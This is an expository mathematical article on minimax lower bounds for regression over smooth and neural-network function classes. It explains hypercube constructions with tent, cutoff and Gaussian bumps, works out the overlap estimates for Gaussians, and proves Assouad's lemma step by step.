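# Minimax lower bounds for regression over neural-network classes, proved with grids of Gaussian bumps

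## The regression problem and what a minimax lower bound claims

Regression is the problem of estimating an unknown function from n inputs and, for each input, an output equal to the function's value there plus a random error. The estimate should cover the whole function, including its values at inputs that were not measured. One way to produce it is to fit a neural network to the data, and a much older way is to average the outputs of nearby inputs. Statisticians compare methods by how quickly the error falls as n grows. A minimax lower bound is a theorem that, over a stated class of functions, no method's worst-case error can fall faster than a certain rate.

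The best-known rates of this kind are for smooth functions and date from 1982. More recent theorems concern classes of functions defined by neural networks. Many of the proofs divide the input space into cells, put a small bump in some of them, and show that n noisy measurements are too few to tell which cells hold a bump.

### The model

The usual model supposes n independent pairs $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n)$ with

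$$Y_i = f(X_i) + \xi_i .$$

Each input $X_i$ is uniform on the cube $[0,1]^d$, so d counts the input coordinates. Each noise term $\xi_i$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the inputs. The function f is the target. An estimator is any rule that turns the n pairs into a function $\hat f$ on the cube, and its error is the squared $L^2$ distance

$$\|\hat f-f\|^2=\int_{[0,1]^d}\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)^2\,dx .$$

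Because the inputs are uniform, this integral is also the average squared gap between $\hat f$ and f at a fresh input. The expected squared error of using $\hat f$ to predict a fresh output Y is that gap plus $\sigma^2$, and no method removes the $\sigma^2$. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, call the total the expected risk and the gap the excess risk. Minimax bounds concern the gap, which varies with the random data, so we average it over data sets. This mean, $\mathbb E_f\|\hat f-f\|^2$, is the risk of $\hat f$ at f.

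Real inputs are rarely uniform and real noise is rarely Gaussian. But a lower bound proved for the uniform-Gaussian model also holds for any wider family of input distributions and noise laws that includes it, because the worst case over the family is at least as bad as the worst case within the model.

### The minimax risk

Every target has some estimator that does perfectly on it. Wu (2020), in *Information-theoretic methods for high-dimensional statistics*, gives the plainest example: a rule that throws the data away and always returns the same function g has zero risk when the target happens to be g. An estimator that was best at every target would therefore need zero risk everywhere, and no such estimator exists. To compare estimators one needs a single score for each, and the minimax approach takes the worst case. Let $\mathcal F$ be the target class, the set of functions to which the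 analyst assumes f belongs. An estimator's worst-case risk is its largest expected squared error over all targets in this class,

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_f\|\hat f-f\|^2 .$$

The minimax risk, written $R_n(\mathcal F)$, is the infimum of this quantity over all estimators, that is, the smallest worst-case risk. The analyst has to choose the estimator before seeing $f$, since otherwise Wu's data-discarding rule would bring the minimax risk to zero.

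The infimum ranges over every measurable function of the data (Nowak, 2014, *Minimax Lower Bounds*), and so includes every method anyone could run. It covers networks of any width and depth under any training procedure, methods not yet invented, methods too slow for any computer, and methods tuned to exact knowledge of $\mathcal F$ and $\sigma$. So a minimax lower bound reflects the limited information in n samples and does not depend on computing power or on whether training gets stuck.

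To prove that the minimax risk $R_n(\mathcal F)$ is at most r, it is enough to find one estimator whose risk is at most r at every target in $\mathcal F$, whereas to prove that it is at least r, we must show that every estimator has risk at least r at some target in $\mathcal F$. That target may change with the estimator and with n, so a lower bound does not identify any single function as hard to estimate. If the upper and lower bounds are both multiples of the same power of n, such as $n^{-2/3}$, with constants that do not depend on n, that power is the minimax rate. The constants usually depend on d and $\sigma$ and can be large, and many published pairs of bounds agree only up to powers of log n.

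### Two extreme classes

If $\mathcal F$ contains a single function, the estimator that ignores the data and returns that function has zero risk, so $R_n(\mathcal F)=0$ for every $n$. This holds even if the function is a network with a billion erratic weights. Regression is hard in the minimax sense because the analyst has to tell many alternatives apart, not because any one function is intricate. If the class contains two functions, the risk is positive but falls exponentially in $n$, because comparing likelihoods soon identifies the right one. The same is true of any fixed finite class, so a rate such as $n^{-2/3}$ requires an infinite class.

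At the other extreme, let $\mathcal F$ be all functions on the cube with values between −1 and 1. Here the minimax risk equals 1 for every n, and the proof is short. Cut the cube into N equal cells, with N much larger than n, and let f be +1 or −1 on each cell according to a separate fair coin flip. The n inputs land in at most n cells. In every other cell the data carry no information about the sign, so a prediction v there has expected squared error

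$$\tfrac12(v-1)^2+\tfrac12(v+1)^2 = 1+v^2\ \ge\ 1 .$$

The error averaged over all coin flips is therefore at least $1-n/N$, so some pattern of signs gives the estimator a risk at least that large. With 1,000 samples and 100,000 cells, this bound is 0.99, and N can be arbitrarily large. For an upper bound, the estimator that always returns zero has risk at most 1.

This argument did not use the noise. The risk would stay at 1 even with perfect measurements, because a bounded function's value at one point implies nothing about its value at nearby points. More data does not help either. Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk (2005), in *Optimal global rates of convergence for nonparametric regression with unbounded data*, recall the classical fact that some estimators, including nearest-neighbour averages, have risk that tends to zero at every fixed target. This is consistent with the argument above because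 the bad target changes with n, its sign pattern having finer cells for larger n. But no estimator has a guaranteed rate over all targets, and Kohler and colleagues conclude that one has to restrict the class to get any rate at all. Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (2003) found a similar limit when estimating the smallest mean squared error with which any function of X predicts Y. Every estimate of that number converges arbitrarily slowly for some distribution of the data.

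### Smooth functions and networks

The traditional restriction is smoothness. Fix $\beta>0$ and a radius $C>0$, and let k be the largest integer strictly below $\beta$. In the definition of Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, the Hölder class with smoothness $\beta$ consists of the functions on the cube that have continuous partial derivatives up to order k, all bounded by C in absolute value, and whose derivatives of order exactly k satisfy

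$$|\partial^{\alpha} f(x)-\partial^{\alpha} f(y)|\le C\,\|x-y\|_\infty^{\beta-k}.$$

Here $\partial^{\alpha}$ stands for any such derivative, and $\|x-y\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any coordinate. For $\beta=1$, $k=0$ and the class consists of bounded Lipschitz functions, whose slope never exceeds $C$. For $\beta=2$, the first derivatives must be Lipschitz. For $\beta=1/2$, the class includes functions with cusps, such as a small multiple of the square root of the distance to a point.

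A shallow ReLU network has one hidden layer. It is a function of the form

$$g(x)=c+\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_j\max(w_j\cdot x+b_j,\,0),$$

with W the width. Each term is zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises linearly on the other. A deep ReLU network repeats the step. It starts from $\phi_0(x)=x$, computes $\phi_{\ell+1}(x)=\max(A_\ell\,\phi_\ell(x)+b_\ell,\,0)$ coordinate by coordinate for L hidden layers, and outputs $A_L\phi_L(x)+b_L$. Depth L = 1 gives back the shallow network.

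Neural networks can play two roles in a regression theorem. They can form the target class, if the theorem assumes that the true function is some kind of network, or the estimator class, the set of functions fitted to the data. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, write $\mathcal F$ for the targets and $\mathcal G$ for the fitted networks, and bound the risk of least squares over $\mathcal G$ by a constant times the sum of an approximation error and an estimation error. The approximation error is the squared distance from the worst target in $\mathcal F$ to the nearest member of $\mathcal G$. The estimation error is roughly the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover $\mathcal G$ finely, divided by n. A larger network reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error.

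The minimax risk $R_n(\mathcal F)$ does not depend on $\mathcal G$, so a lower bound for a class $\mathcal F$ of networks applies equally to kernel methods and splines, provided the truth may be any network in $\mathcal F$. Enlarging $\mathcal F$ can raise the minimax risk but cannot lower it.

Theorems about how well networks can approximate functions are also often called "lower bounds", but they are a different kind of result. Nagler proves that for some function with Hölder smoothness $\beta$, every ReLU network of width N and depth L, with weights bounded by a polynomial in N, has a maximum error over the cube of at least a constant times $(N^2L^2\log N)^{-\beta/d}$. This theorem involves no data or noise, and a larger network can achieve a smaller error, whereas a minimax lower bound holds whatever network is chosen.

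### The classical rate

For the Hölder class the minimax risk shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The result goes back to Stone's *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982). Stone states it for the unsquared distance, with exponent $\beta/(2\beta+d)$ for estimating the function itself rather than a derivative. Squaring the distance doubles the exponent. Kohler and colleagues point out that Stone proved both the upper and lower bounds in probability, not in expectation, which makes the lower bound stronger than the form above and the upper bound weaker. They also note that the radius contributes a factor of $C^{2d/(2\beta+d)}$. The proof of the lower bound depends mainly on choosing the right width for a grid of bumps.

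For Lipschitz functions ($\beta=1$), the rate is $n^{-2/3}$ in one dimension and $n^{-1/6}$ in ten. Ignoring constants, a million samples give an error of 0.0001 in one dimension and 0.1 in ten. Halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data in one dimension and 64 times as much in ten, and reaching 0.01 takes a thousand samples and a trillion, respectively. The exponent tends to zero as $d$ grows, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. Extra smoothness offsets this, but the exponent depends only on the ratio $\beta/d$, so ten-dimensional functions need $\beta=10$ to match the one-dimensional Lipschitz rate.

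A lower bound also helps show whether a poor guarantee is due to the method or to the difficulty of the problem. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2017) reviews older results for shallow networks, one of which guarantees only the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d+5)}$. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, that is $n^{-1/4}$, much slower than Stone's rate of $n^{-2/3}$. A local polynomial estimator attains Stone's rate, so the lower bound is tight and the shortfall comes from the fitted networks or their analysis. Nagler has since shown that least squares over deep, fully connected ReLU networks of suitable size reaches $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ with no logarithmic factor.

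No estimator can improve the exponent over the Hölder class, so faster learning in high dimension requires a smaller target class. The same 2017 paper describes one, the functions whose frequency-weighted Fourier transform has a finite absolute integral $C_f$. Shallow networks achieve a risk of order $C_f\,(d\log n/n)^{1/2}$ on this class, and the exponent 1/2 does not depend on the dimension.

### How far apart are two data sets?

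All the lower-bound proofs use a measure of how easily n samples can distinguish a target f from some other function g. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, under f, of the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability density under f to its density under g. It is zero when the two distributions coincide. In the uniform-Gaussian model it has an exact formula.

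Start with one pair (x, y). The input has density 1 under both functions, so only the Gaussian factors differ, and the log ratio is

$$\frac{(y-g(x))^2-(y-f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If f is the truth, then $y=f(x)+\xi$. Substituting this turns the numerator into $(f(x)-g(x))^2+2\xi\,(f(x)-g(x))$. The noise has mean zero, so the second term averages out. Averaging the first term over uniform x gives $\|f-g\|^2$. For n independent pairs the log ratios add up, and the result is

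$$\mathrm{KL}(P_f^n,P_g^n)=\frac{n}{2\sigma^2}\,\|f-g\|^2 ,$$

where $P_f^n$ is the distribution of the n pairs when the target is f. The divergence is not symmetric in general, but here it is. Better still, it contains the same squared distance that measures the estimator's error. A proof needs functions far apart in error and close together in divergence, and the formula puts both requirements on one scale.

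An example from the lecture notes *Minimax Theory*, with $\sigma=1$ and $d=1$, compares the zero function with one that starts at height $\varepsilon$ at $x=0$ and descends with slope $-1$ to zero at $x=\varepsilon$. The squared distance is $\varepsilon^3/3$, so each sample contributes $\varepsilon^3/6$ to the divergence. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the divergence is about 0.17. Only about a hundred inputs fall where the functions differ, and there the difference is at most a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. If the target is equally likely to be either function, even the best possible test picks the wrong one at least 38% of the time.

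The formula also shows why theorems about network classes cap some norm of the weights. Shallow networks of unlimited width can approximate every continuous function on the cube, and hence, in $L^2$ distance, the wild sign patterns from the class of all bounded functions. If a network g is so close to such a pattern f that $n\|f-g\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is negligible, data from g are practically indistinguishable from data from f, and an estimator that fails on f also fails on g. So the minimax risk over all shallow networks with values in [−1, 1] is 1 for every n, the same as without the restriction to networks.

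Two functions whose divergence is at most 1 have squared distance at most $2\sigma^2/n$. For n = 1,000 and $\sigma=1$ that is 0.002 in any dimension, while the Lipschitz rate is 0.01 for d = 1 and about 0.3 for d = 10. A lower bound based on a single hard-to-separate pair is too small to match these rates, so the proofs need a large collection of functions that grows with n.

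## Bumps on a grid: building many functions that are hard to tell apart

The usual way to build such a collection is to start from one function, often zero, and add any subset of a fixed set of small perturbations. Thirty perturbations give about a billion functions, and the number of perturbations can grow with n.

### The construction

For an integer $m\ge 2$, we divide $[0,1]^d$ into $M=m^d=h^{-d}$ cells of side $h=1/m$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. Let $x_j$ be the centre of cell $j$. *Deep Bootstrap* (2026), which bounds the error of estimating conditional densities, uses half-open cells so that no point belongs to two of them.

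Next, fix a function K on $\mathbb R^d$, the bump, that is zero outside $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]^d$. Shrinking it by a factor h and moving it to $x_j$ gives a copy that fits cell j exactly:

$$\varphi_j(x)=K\!\left(\frac{x-x_j}{h}\right).$$

Finally, take a string $\omega=(\omega_1,\dots,\omega_M)$ of zeros and ones and set

$$f_\omega(x)=A\sum_{j=1}^{M}\omega_j\,\varphi_j(x).$$

The digit $\omega_j$ switches the bump in cell j on or off, and A is the amplitude. The $2^M$ strings give $2^M$ functions, called the hypercube of functions. Its corners are the strings, and its edges join strings that differ in one digit.

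The bumps can also be added to a nonzero starting function. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (Zhou, 2026) studies a learner who already has a fixed predictor $f_0$, such as a pretrained model. The construction adds the bumps to $f_0$, so every function in the hypercube contains the same $f_0$, and it cancels when we subtract one function from another.

The target class limits the amplitude A because narrower bumps are steeper. Shrinking K by a factor h multiplies its derivatives of order k by $h^{-k}$ and its Hölder constant for smoothness $\beta$ by $h^{-\beta}$, so A can be at most a constant times $h^\beta$. Using many bumps at once barely changes this limit. When $\beta\le1$, the segment between two points in different cells leaves the first cell and enters the second at points where the function is zero. Applying the Hölder bound to the two end pieces shows that the Hölder constant of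 the sum is at most $2^{1-\beta}$ times that of a single bump, a factor of 1 for Lipschitz functions.

*Manifold-Aware Information Gain and Lower Bounds for Gaussian-Process Bandits* (2026) uses a Sobolev-type norm that compares the function's values at pairs of distant points, so two bumps with disjoint supports still contribute a cross term. Even so, the squared norm of the sum of the bumps is at most a constant times the sum of their squared norms, and the constant does not depend on the number of bumps.

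### The distance formula

The difference between two members of the hypercube is $A\sum_j(\omega_j-\omega'_j)\varphi_j$. Squaring it produces products $\varphi_j\varphi_k$, and for $j\neq k$ these are zero everywhere because the two bumps live in different cells. In the remaining terms $(\omega_j-\omega'_j)^2$ is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they agree. The substitution $u=(x-x_j)/h$ gives $\int\varphi_j^2=h^d\int K^2$ for every cell, so

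$$\|f_\omega-f_{\omega'}\|^2=A^2h^d\,\|K\|^2\,\rho(\omega,\omega'),$$

where $\|K\|^2=\int K(u)^2du$ and $\rho$ is the Hamming distance, the number of cells in which the two functions differ. *Exponential Family Trend Filtering on Lattices* (2022) relies on the same identity.

For Gaussian noise, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two data sets is $n/(2\sigma^2)$ times this squared distance, so it is also proportional to the Hamming distance. *A Statistical Analysis for Supervised Deep Learning with Exponential Families* (2024) covers other kinds of output and bounds the divergence by a constant times the same product of n, the Hamming distance and the squared norm of one bump. An estimator with a small error must therefore get most of the digits right, but the data give little information about each digit. Proving a lower bound for every estimator requires one more argument.

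For example, suppose $d=1$, $n=1{,}000$, $\sigma=1$ and there are ten cells of length 0.1. Let $K$ be the tent $\max(1-2|u|,0)$, which has $\|K\|^2=1/3$. The steepest slope of $f_\omega$ is $2A/h$, so $A=0.05$ keeps all 1,024 functions Lipschitz with constant 1. Two functions that differ in a single cell have squared distance $0.05^2\times0.1/3\approx0.00008$, and the divergence between their data sets is about 0.04. If an analyst knows the other nine digits of $\omega$, and the tenth bump is equally likely to be present or absent, the best possible test for that bump is wrong about 44% of the time. Two functions that differ in all ten cells have ten times the squared distance, about 0.0008.

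### Why the bumps are local and the cells fill the cube

Flipping $\omega_j$ changes the function only inside cell j, so samples that fall elsewhere cancel in the log-likelihood ratio between the two functions. Only the samples in cell j, $nh^d$ of them on average, are informative about bump j. In the tent example that is 100 samples per bump, and the average of their noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, twice the height of the bump.

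In high dimension, a cell may contain no samples. With $d=10$ and only two intervals per axis there are 1,024 cells, and 1,000 random inputs leave about 38% of them empty. With three intervals per axis there are 59,049 cells, and at least 98% are empty. The data give no information about the bump in an empty cell, even if the measurements are exact, as with the random signs for bounded functions. *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) extends the argument to algorithms that choose their inputs one by one, because with fewer queries than bumps, some bump contains no query.

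Locality also helps the functions satisfy the constraints of the class. A Hölder class limits height and steepness at every point. Bumps in separate cells don't overlap, so a function that includes all the bumps is no taller than a single bump. Waves that extend over the whole cube can also be orthogonal, but where the crests of M waves of height A coincide, their sum has height MA.

A single bump is enough if only the error at one point matters. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) places one bump of height of order $h^\alpha$ at the point of interest, where $\alpha\le1$ is the Hölder smoothness. If the inputs lie on a set of dimension $d^*$, the bump's support has probability of order $h^{d^*}$ and the divergence from the zero function is of order $nh^{2\alpha+d^*}$. The squared error is of order $h^{2\alpha}$ at the centre of the bump, but only $h^{2\alpha+d^*}$ when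 averaged over the whole input space, because the bump is nonzero on such a small part of it.

Using the full grid of bumps cancels the factor $h^d$. When all M digits differ, the squared distance is $MA^2h^d\|K\|^2=A^2\|K\|^2$, which depends on h only through A. The factors cancel because the cells fill the cube, so $M=h^{-d}$. Using a constant fraction of the cells would change the distance only by a constant factor, but using a fixed number of cells would bring back the factor $h^d$. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) leaves the number of cells used as a free parameter, up to the full grid.

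If the target depends on only a few coordinates, the grid should cover only those. *Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles* (2025) puts its on/off perturbations on cubes in the s relevant coordinates, where one perturbation of amplitude a has squared norm of order $a^2h^s$.

Disjoint cells remove the cross terms, but the distance formula only requires that the products of different bumps integrate to zero. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (2026) treats targets that are sums of functions of one coordinate each. Bumps along different axes overlap because each extends across the whole cube in the other coordinates. The construction uses odd bumps, whose positive and negative halves cancel, and obtains about $d/h$ orthogonal directions instead of $h^{-d}$.

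### Gaussian bumps and their overlap

A Gaussian is never exactly zero, so a Gaussian bump extends beyond its cell. If each bump has standard deviation $h/4$, which corresponds to $K(u)=e^{-8|u|^2}$, it still has $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of its peak height at the middle of a cell's face, two standard deviations from the centre. The cross terms between bumps therefore no longer vanish, and the distance formula is only approximate.

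The cross terms have an exact expression. Label the cells by integer vectors j and k, so that $|j-k|$ is the distance between two centres in units of h. Completing the square in the exponent gives, over the whole of $\mathbb R^d$,

$$\int\varphi_j\varphi_k\,dx=\left(\frac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,h\right)^{\!d}e^{-4|j-k|^2}.$$

The first factor is the squared norm of one bump. The second is the normalised overlap, which is $e^{-4}\approx0.018$ for cells that share a face, $e^{-8}\approx0.0003$ for cells one step apart along two axes, and $e^{-16}$ for cells two steps apart along one axis. Let G be the $M\times M$ matrix of normalised overlaps and let $c=\omega-\omega'$, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. Then

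$$\|f_\omega-f_{\omega'}\|^2_{\mathbb R^d}=A^2\left(\frac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,h\right)^{\!d}c^{\top}Gc .$$

The squares of the entries of c sum to the Hamming distance $\rho$, so $c^\top Gc$ is at least $\rho$ times the smallest eigenvalue of G.

A standard lower bound on that eigenvalue is 1 (the diagonal entry) minus the largest sum of off-diagonal entries in a row. Each overlap is tiny, but a cell in high dimension has many neighbours, so their sum can be large. For $d=10$ the sum is 0.43, which gives a bound of 0.57. From $d=20$ onwards the sum exceeds 1, so the bound is negative and useless.

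A better estimate comes from the product form of the Gaussian. The exponent $|j-k|^2$ is a sum over coordinates, so every entry of G is a product of d one-dimensional overlaps. This makes G the Kronecker product of d copies of the $m\times m$ matrix T with entries $e^{-4(a-b)^2}$, and the eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of the eigenvalues of its factors. In T the off-diagonal entries of a row add up to at most $2e^{-4}+2e^{-16}+\dots\approx0.037$, so the eigenvalues of T lie between 0.963 and 1.037. Therefore

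$$0.963^d\,\rho\ \le\ c^\top Gc\ \le\ 1.037^d\,\rho .$$

The lower factor is 0.69 for $d=10$ and 0.02 for $d=100$. It is always positive, so the Hamming distance still gives a lower bound on the $L^2$ distance for every $h$, but the constant shrinks as $d$ grows.

The constant 0.963 cannot be improved for large grids. To see this, we colour the cells like a chessboard and compare the function that has bumps on all the black cells with the one that has bumps on all the white cells. Neighbouring entries of c then have opposite signs, every overlap between bumps in cells that share a face reduces the distance, and the ratio $c^\top Gc/\rho$ approaches $0.963^d$ as m grows. This alternating pattern has Fourier frequency $(\pi,\dots,\pi)$, which *The Interpolation Theory of Radial Basis Functions* (2010) also uses to find the sharp bound on the inverses of matrices built from distances between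 grid points.

Similar estimates exist for other arrangements of centres. *Oscillation of Fourier transform and Markov-Bernstein inequalities* gives a lower bound on the $L^2$ norm of a sum of evenly spaced Gaussians on the line in terms of the size of its coefficients. For centres that do not form a grid, *Spectral alignment of kernel matrices and applications* (2024) gives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix in terms of the separation of the centres and the Fourier transform of the kernel.

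A standard deviation of h/4 is a compromise between reducing overlap and keeping the norm large. At h/2, the overlap of neighbours is $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, the smallest eigenvalue of T falls to about 0.30, and for $d=10$ the lower factor is 0.000006. Much narrower Gaussians hardly overlap but have a smaller norm. Even at h/4, the norm matters more than the overlap in high dimension. For $d=10$, the norm factor $(\sqrt\pi/4)^{10}$ is about 0.0003, while the overlap factor is 0.69. The norm of compact bumps also shrinks with dimension. For example, the product of ten tents has squared norm $3^{-10}\approx0.00002$.

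One can also move the Gaussians further apart. *Minimax bounds for estimating multivariate Gaussian location mixtures* (2020) studies the estimation of a probability density made of Gaussians of fixed width, and one of its hypercubes has centres separated by at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. At a spacing of $b\sqrt{\log n}$ standard deviations, the normalised overlap is $n^{-b^2/4}$, which is negligible for large $n$. But fewer bumps fit into the same space, so the lower bound loses logarithmic factors. The eigenvalue argument avoids this loss because it works with a spacing of four standard deviations.

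### Restricting the functions to the cube

The risk integrates only over $[0,1]^d$, but the overlap calculation integrated over all of $\mathbb R^d$, so the bumps beside the faces of the cube lose a little of their norm. In one dimension, the first centre is two standard deviations from the end of the interval, and 0.23% of that bump's squared mass lies outside.

The matrix of overlaps on $[0,1]$ is T minus the matrix of overlaps outside $[0,1]$. The subtracted matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it lowers the smallest eigenvalue of T by at most its trace, which is 0.0047 for the two ends together. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore still at least 0.958. The Kronecker structure still holds because the cube is a product of intervals, and the factor for $d=10$ is at least 0.65 instead of 0.69.

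Each bump's tails also extend beyond its own cell. In ten dimensions, about 4.6% of its squared mass lies outside that cell, so samples in neighbouring cells give a little information about the bump.

Setting each Gaussian to zero outside its cell would make the distance formula exact again, but the function would jump by up to $0.135A$ at the cell boundary. A function with a jump violates the Hölder condition for every $\beta>0$. It also lies outside every class defined by an integrable Fourier transform, because functions with such transforms are continuous. Subtracting $e^{-2}$ from the Gaussian and keeping only the positive part replaces the jump with a kink, which is acceptable for $\beta\le1$ but not for smoother classes.

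### What Gaussians offer in return

The Fourier transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian. With the convention $\hat f(\xi)=\int f(x)e^{-2\pi i x\cdot\xi}dx$, the transform of a whole member of the hypercube is

$$\hat f_\omega(\xi)=A\left(\frac{\pi}{8}\right)^{\!d/2}h^d\,e^{-\pi^2h^2|\xi|^2/8}\ \sum_{j}\omega_j\,e^{-2\pi i x_j\cdot\xi}.$$

The sum depends only on which bumps are present, and the factor in front of it depends only on their shape. Any bump shape gives such a factorisation, but for a Gaussian the shape factor is explicit, positive and extremely small at frequencies well above 1/h.

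Some target classes limit the spectral Barron norm, the integral of $|\hat f(\xi)|$ weighted by $(1+|\xi|)^s$, where s is the order. *Spectral Barron space for deep neural network approximation* (2023) gives a short calculation for a single Gaussian. Because the Fourier transform of a Gaussian is positive, the transform's unweighted integral equals the Gaussian's value at the origin, which is 1 for any width or dimension. For weights $|\xi|^s$ with s between 0 and 1, a lemma in the paper gives an explicit bound that grows as the Gaussian narrows. A separate calculation is needed to find how the norm of a whole grid grows with the number of bumps.

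The table compares three one-dimensional bumps, scaled to the cell $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$.

| Bump | Formula | $\lVert K\rVert^2$ | Smoothness | Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | $\max(1-2\lvert u\rvert,0)$ | 0.33 | Lipschitz | explicit, falls off like $\lvert\xi\rvert^{-2}$ |
| Smooth cutoff | $e^{-4u^2/(1-4u^2)}$ in the cell, 0 outside | 0.49 | every order | no elementary formula, falls off faster than any power |
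| Gaussian | $e^{-8u^2}$ | 0.44 | every order | explicit, falls off like $e^{-\pi^2\xi^2/8}$ |

The tent also has an explicit transform, but it decays so slowly that the spectral Barron norm is infinite for every order $s\ge1$.

### How recent proofs choose

For Lipschitz functions the tent is enough, and its integrals can be done by hand. The two-function example in *Minimax Theory* used half a tent. Smoother classes need a smoother bump, and most recent proofs use a smooth cutoff with compact support. The one in the table is a rescaled version of $e^{-|v|^2/(1-|v|^2)}$, which *Simultaneous Near-Optimal Region Identification in Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) uses in a problem about locating the best inputs of a simulator. It lies below the Gaussian $e^{-|v|^2}$, nearly equals it near the centre, and reaches zero at $|v|=1$ together with all its derivatives. Many proofs give no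 formula for the bump, because the result depends only on its norm and smoothness. Zhou requires only that the bump fit in the unit cell, be positive at the centre, and have Hölder norm at most 1 and a finite, nonzero $L^2$ norm.

Some problems require the bumps to have an additional property. Tang and Yang (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions*, estimate a whole conditional distribution, so they use bumps that integrate to zero, and adding one does not change the total probability. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, also place scaled smooth cutoffs on a grid, but they use them to show how badly networks with bounded weights approximate some smooth functions, a question that involves no noisy data.

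Some classes contain no compactly supported bumps. The functions associated with the squared-exponential kernel, a standard choice for Gaussian processes, are analytic, so any that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere. *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026) starts from a construction by Scarlett and colleagues (2017) that takes a function with large values only near the origin and shifts it to the points of a uniform grid. Each shifted function has a single peak, so there are only as many functions as grid points, far fewer than in a hypercube construction.

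For spectral Barron classes, both kinds of bump can be used. *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (2022) uses smooth compact bumps with signs ±1 instead of the digits 0 and 1. Ma and Yang build their hypercube without bumps.

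## From the hypercube to a bound on every estimator: Assouad, Fano and Le Cam

Assouad's lemma treats each digit of $\omega$ as a separate test between two functions, one with the bump in the corresponding cell and one without it. Each test has a sizeable chance of failing, and the lemma adds up the resulting errors over all cells.

### Assouad's lemma, line by line

Suppose that every $f_\omega$ in the hypercube belongs to the target class $\mathcal F$ and that each bump is zero outside its own cell. Write $\kappa$ for the squared norm $\|K\|^2$ of the bump, and fix any estimator $\hat f$. Its worst-case risk over $\mathcal F$ is at least its average risk over the hypercube:

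$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E_f\|\hat f-f\|^2\ \ge\ \frac1{2^M}\sum_{\omega}\mathbb E_\omega\|\hat f-f_\omega\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathbb E_\omega$ is the expectation when the target is $f_\omega$. Because we average over the targets, we don't have to find the one on which this particular estimator does badly.

Let $C_j$ be the j-th cell. Inside it $f_\omega$ equals $A\omega_j\varphi_j$, whatever the other digits are, and the cells fill the cube. So the error splits into one term per cell:

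$$\|\hat f-f_\omega\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^M\int_{C_j}\big(\hat f-A\omega_j\varphi_j\big)^2dx .$$

Now fix one cell j. Pair each string that has $\omega_j=0$ with the string that has $\omega_j=1$ and agrees with it everywhere else, which makes $2^{M-1}$ pairs. For one such pair, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of the n data points. Both densities are at least $\min(p_0,p_1)$, so the pair's two errors in cell j satisfy

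$$\mathbb E_0\!\int_{C_j}\!\hat f^2+\mathbb E_1\!\int_{C_j}\!(\hat f-A\varphi_j)^2\ \ge\ \int\Big[\int_{C_j}\!\hat f^2+(\hat f-A\varphi_j)^2\,dx\Big]\min(p_0,p_1),$$

where the outer integral runs over all possible data sets. For any numbers a and b, $a^2+(a-b)^2\ge b^2/2$, with equality at $a=b/2$. The square bracket is therefore at least $\tfrac12A^2\int\varphi_j^2=\tfrac12A^2h^d\kappa$, and this holds for every value that $\hat f$ could take.

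The remaining integral of $\min(p_0,p_1)$ equals $1-\mathrm{TV}$, where the total variation distance TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The integral is also the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities of a test between the two strings, because the best test picks the string with the larger density, so its error probabilities sum to the integral of the smaller density.

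Each pair thus contributes at least $\tfrac12A^2h^d\kappa(1-\mathrm{TV})$. There are $2^{M-1}$ pairs, each with weight $2^{-M}$, so cell j contributes $\tfrac14A^2h^d\kappa(1-\mathrm{TV})$. Adding up the $M=h^{-d}$ cells cancels the factor $h^d$. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, handles the last factor. The two strings of a pair differ in one cell, so their Kullback-Leibler divergence is $nA^2h^d\kappa/(2\sigma^2)$, and

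$$R_n(\mathcal F)\ \ge\ \frac{A^2\kappa}{4}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{nA^2h^d\kappa}{4\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The bound also covers networks trained from random initial weights. For each fixed seed, the bound holds for the average error over the hypercube, so it also holds after averaging over seeds.

Under the square root, $nh^d$ is the expected number of samples in a cell and $A^2\kappa$ is the mean squared height of a bump over its cell. If their product is at most $\sigma^2$, the bracket is at least 1/2 and the risk is at least $A^2\kappa/8$. Raising $A$ increases the factor outside the bracket but shrinks the bracket. Since the class ties $A$ to $h$, the strength of the bound depends on the bandwidth $h$.

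The factor 1/4 in front is the best possible. An estimator that ignores the data and returns every bump at half its height is off by $\tfrac12A\varphi_j$ in every cell, so its squared error is exactly $A^2\kappa/4$ at every corner of the hypercube. Many textbook versions have 1/8 instead, because they first turn the estimator into a test and count an error only when the test fails. The constant inside the square root is slightly loose because of Pinsker's inequality.

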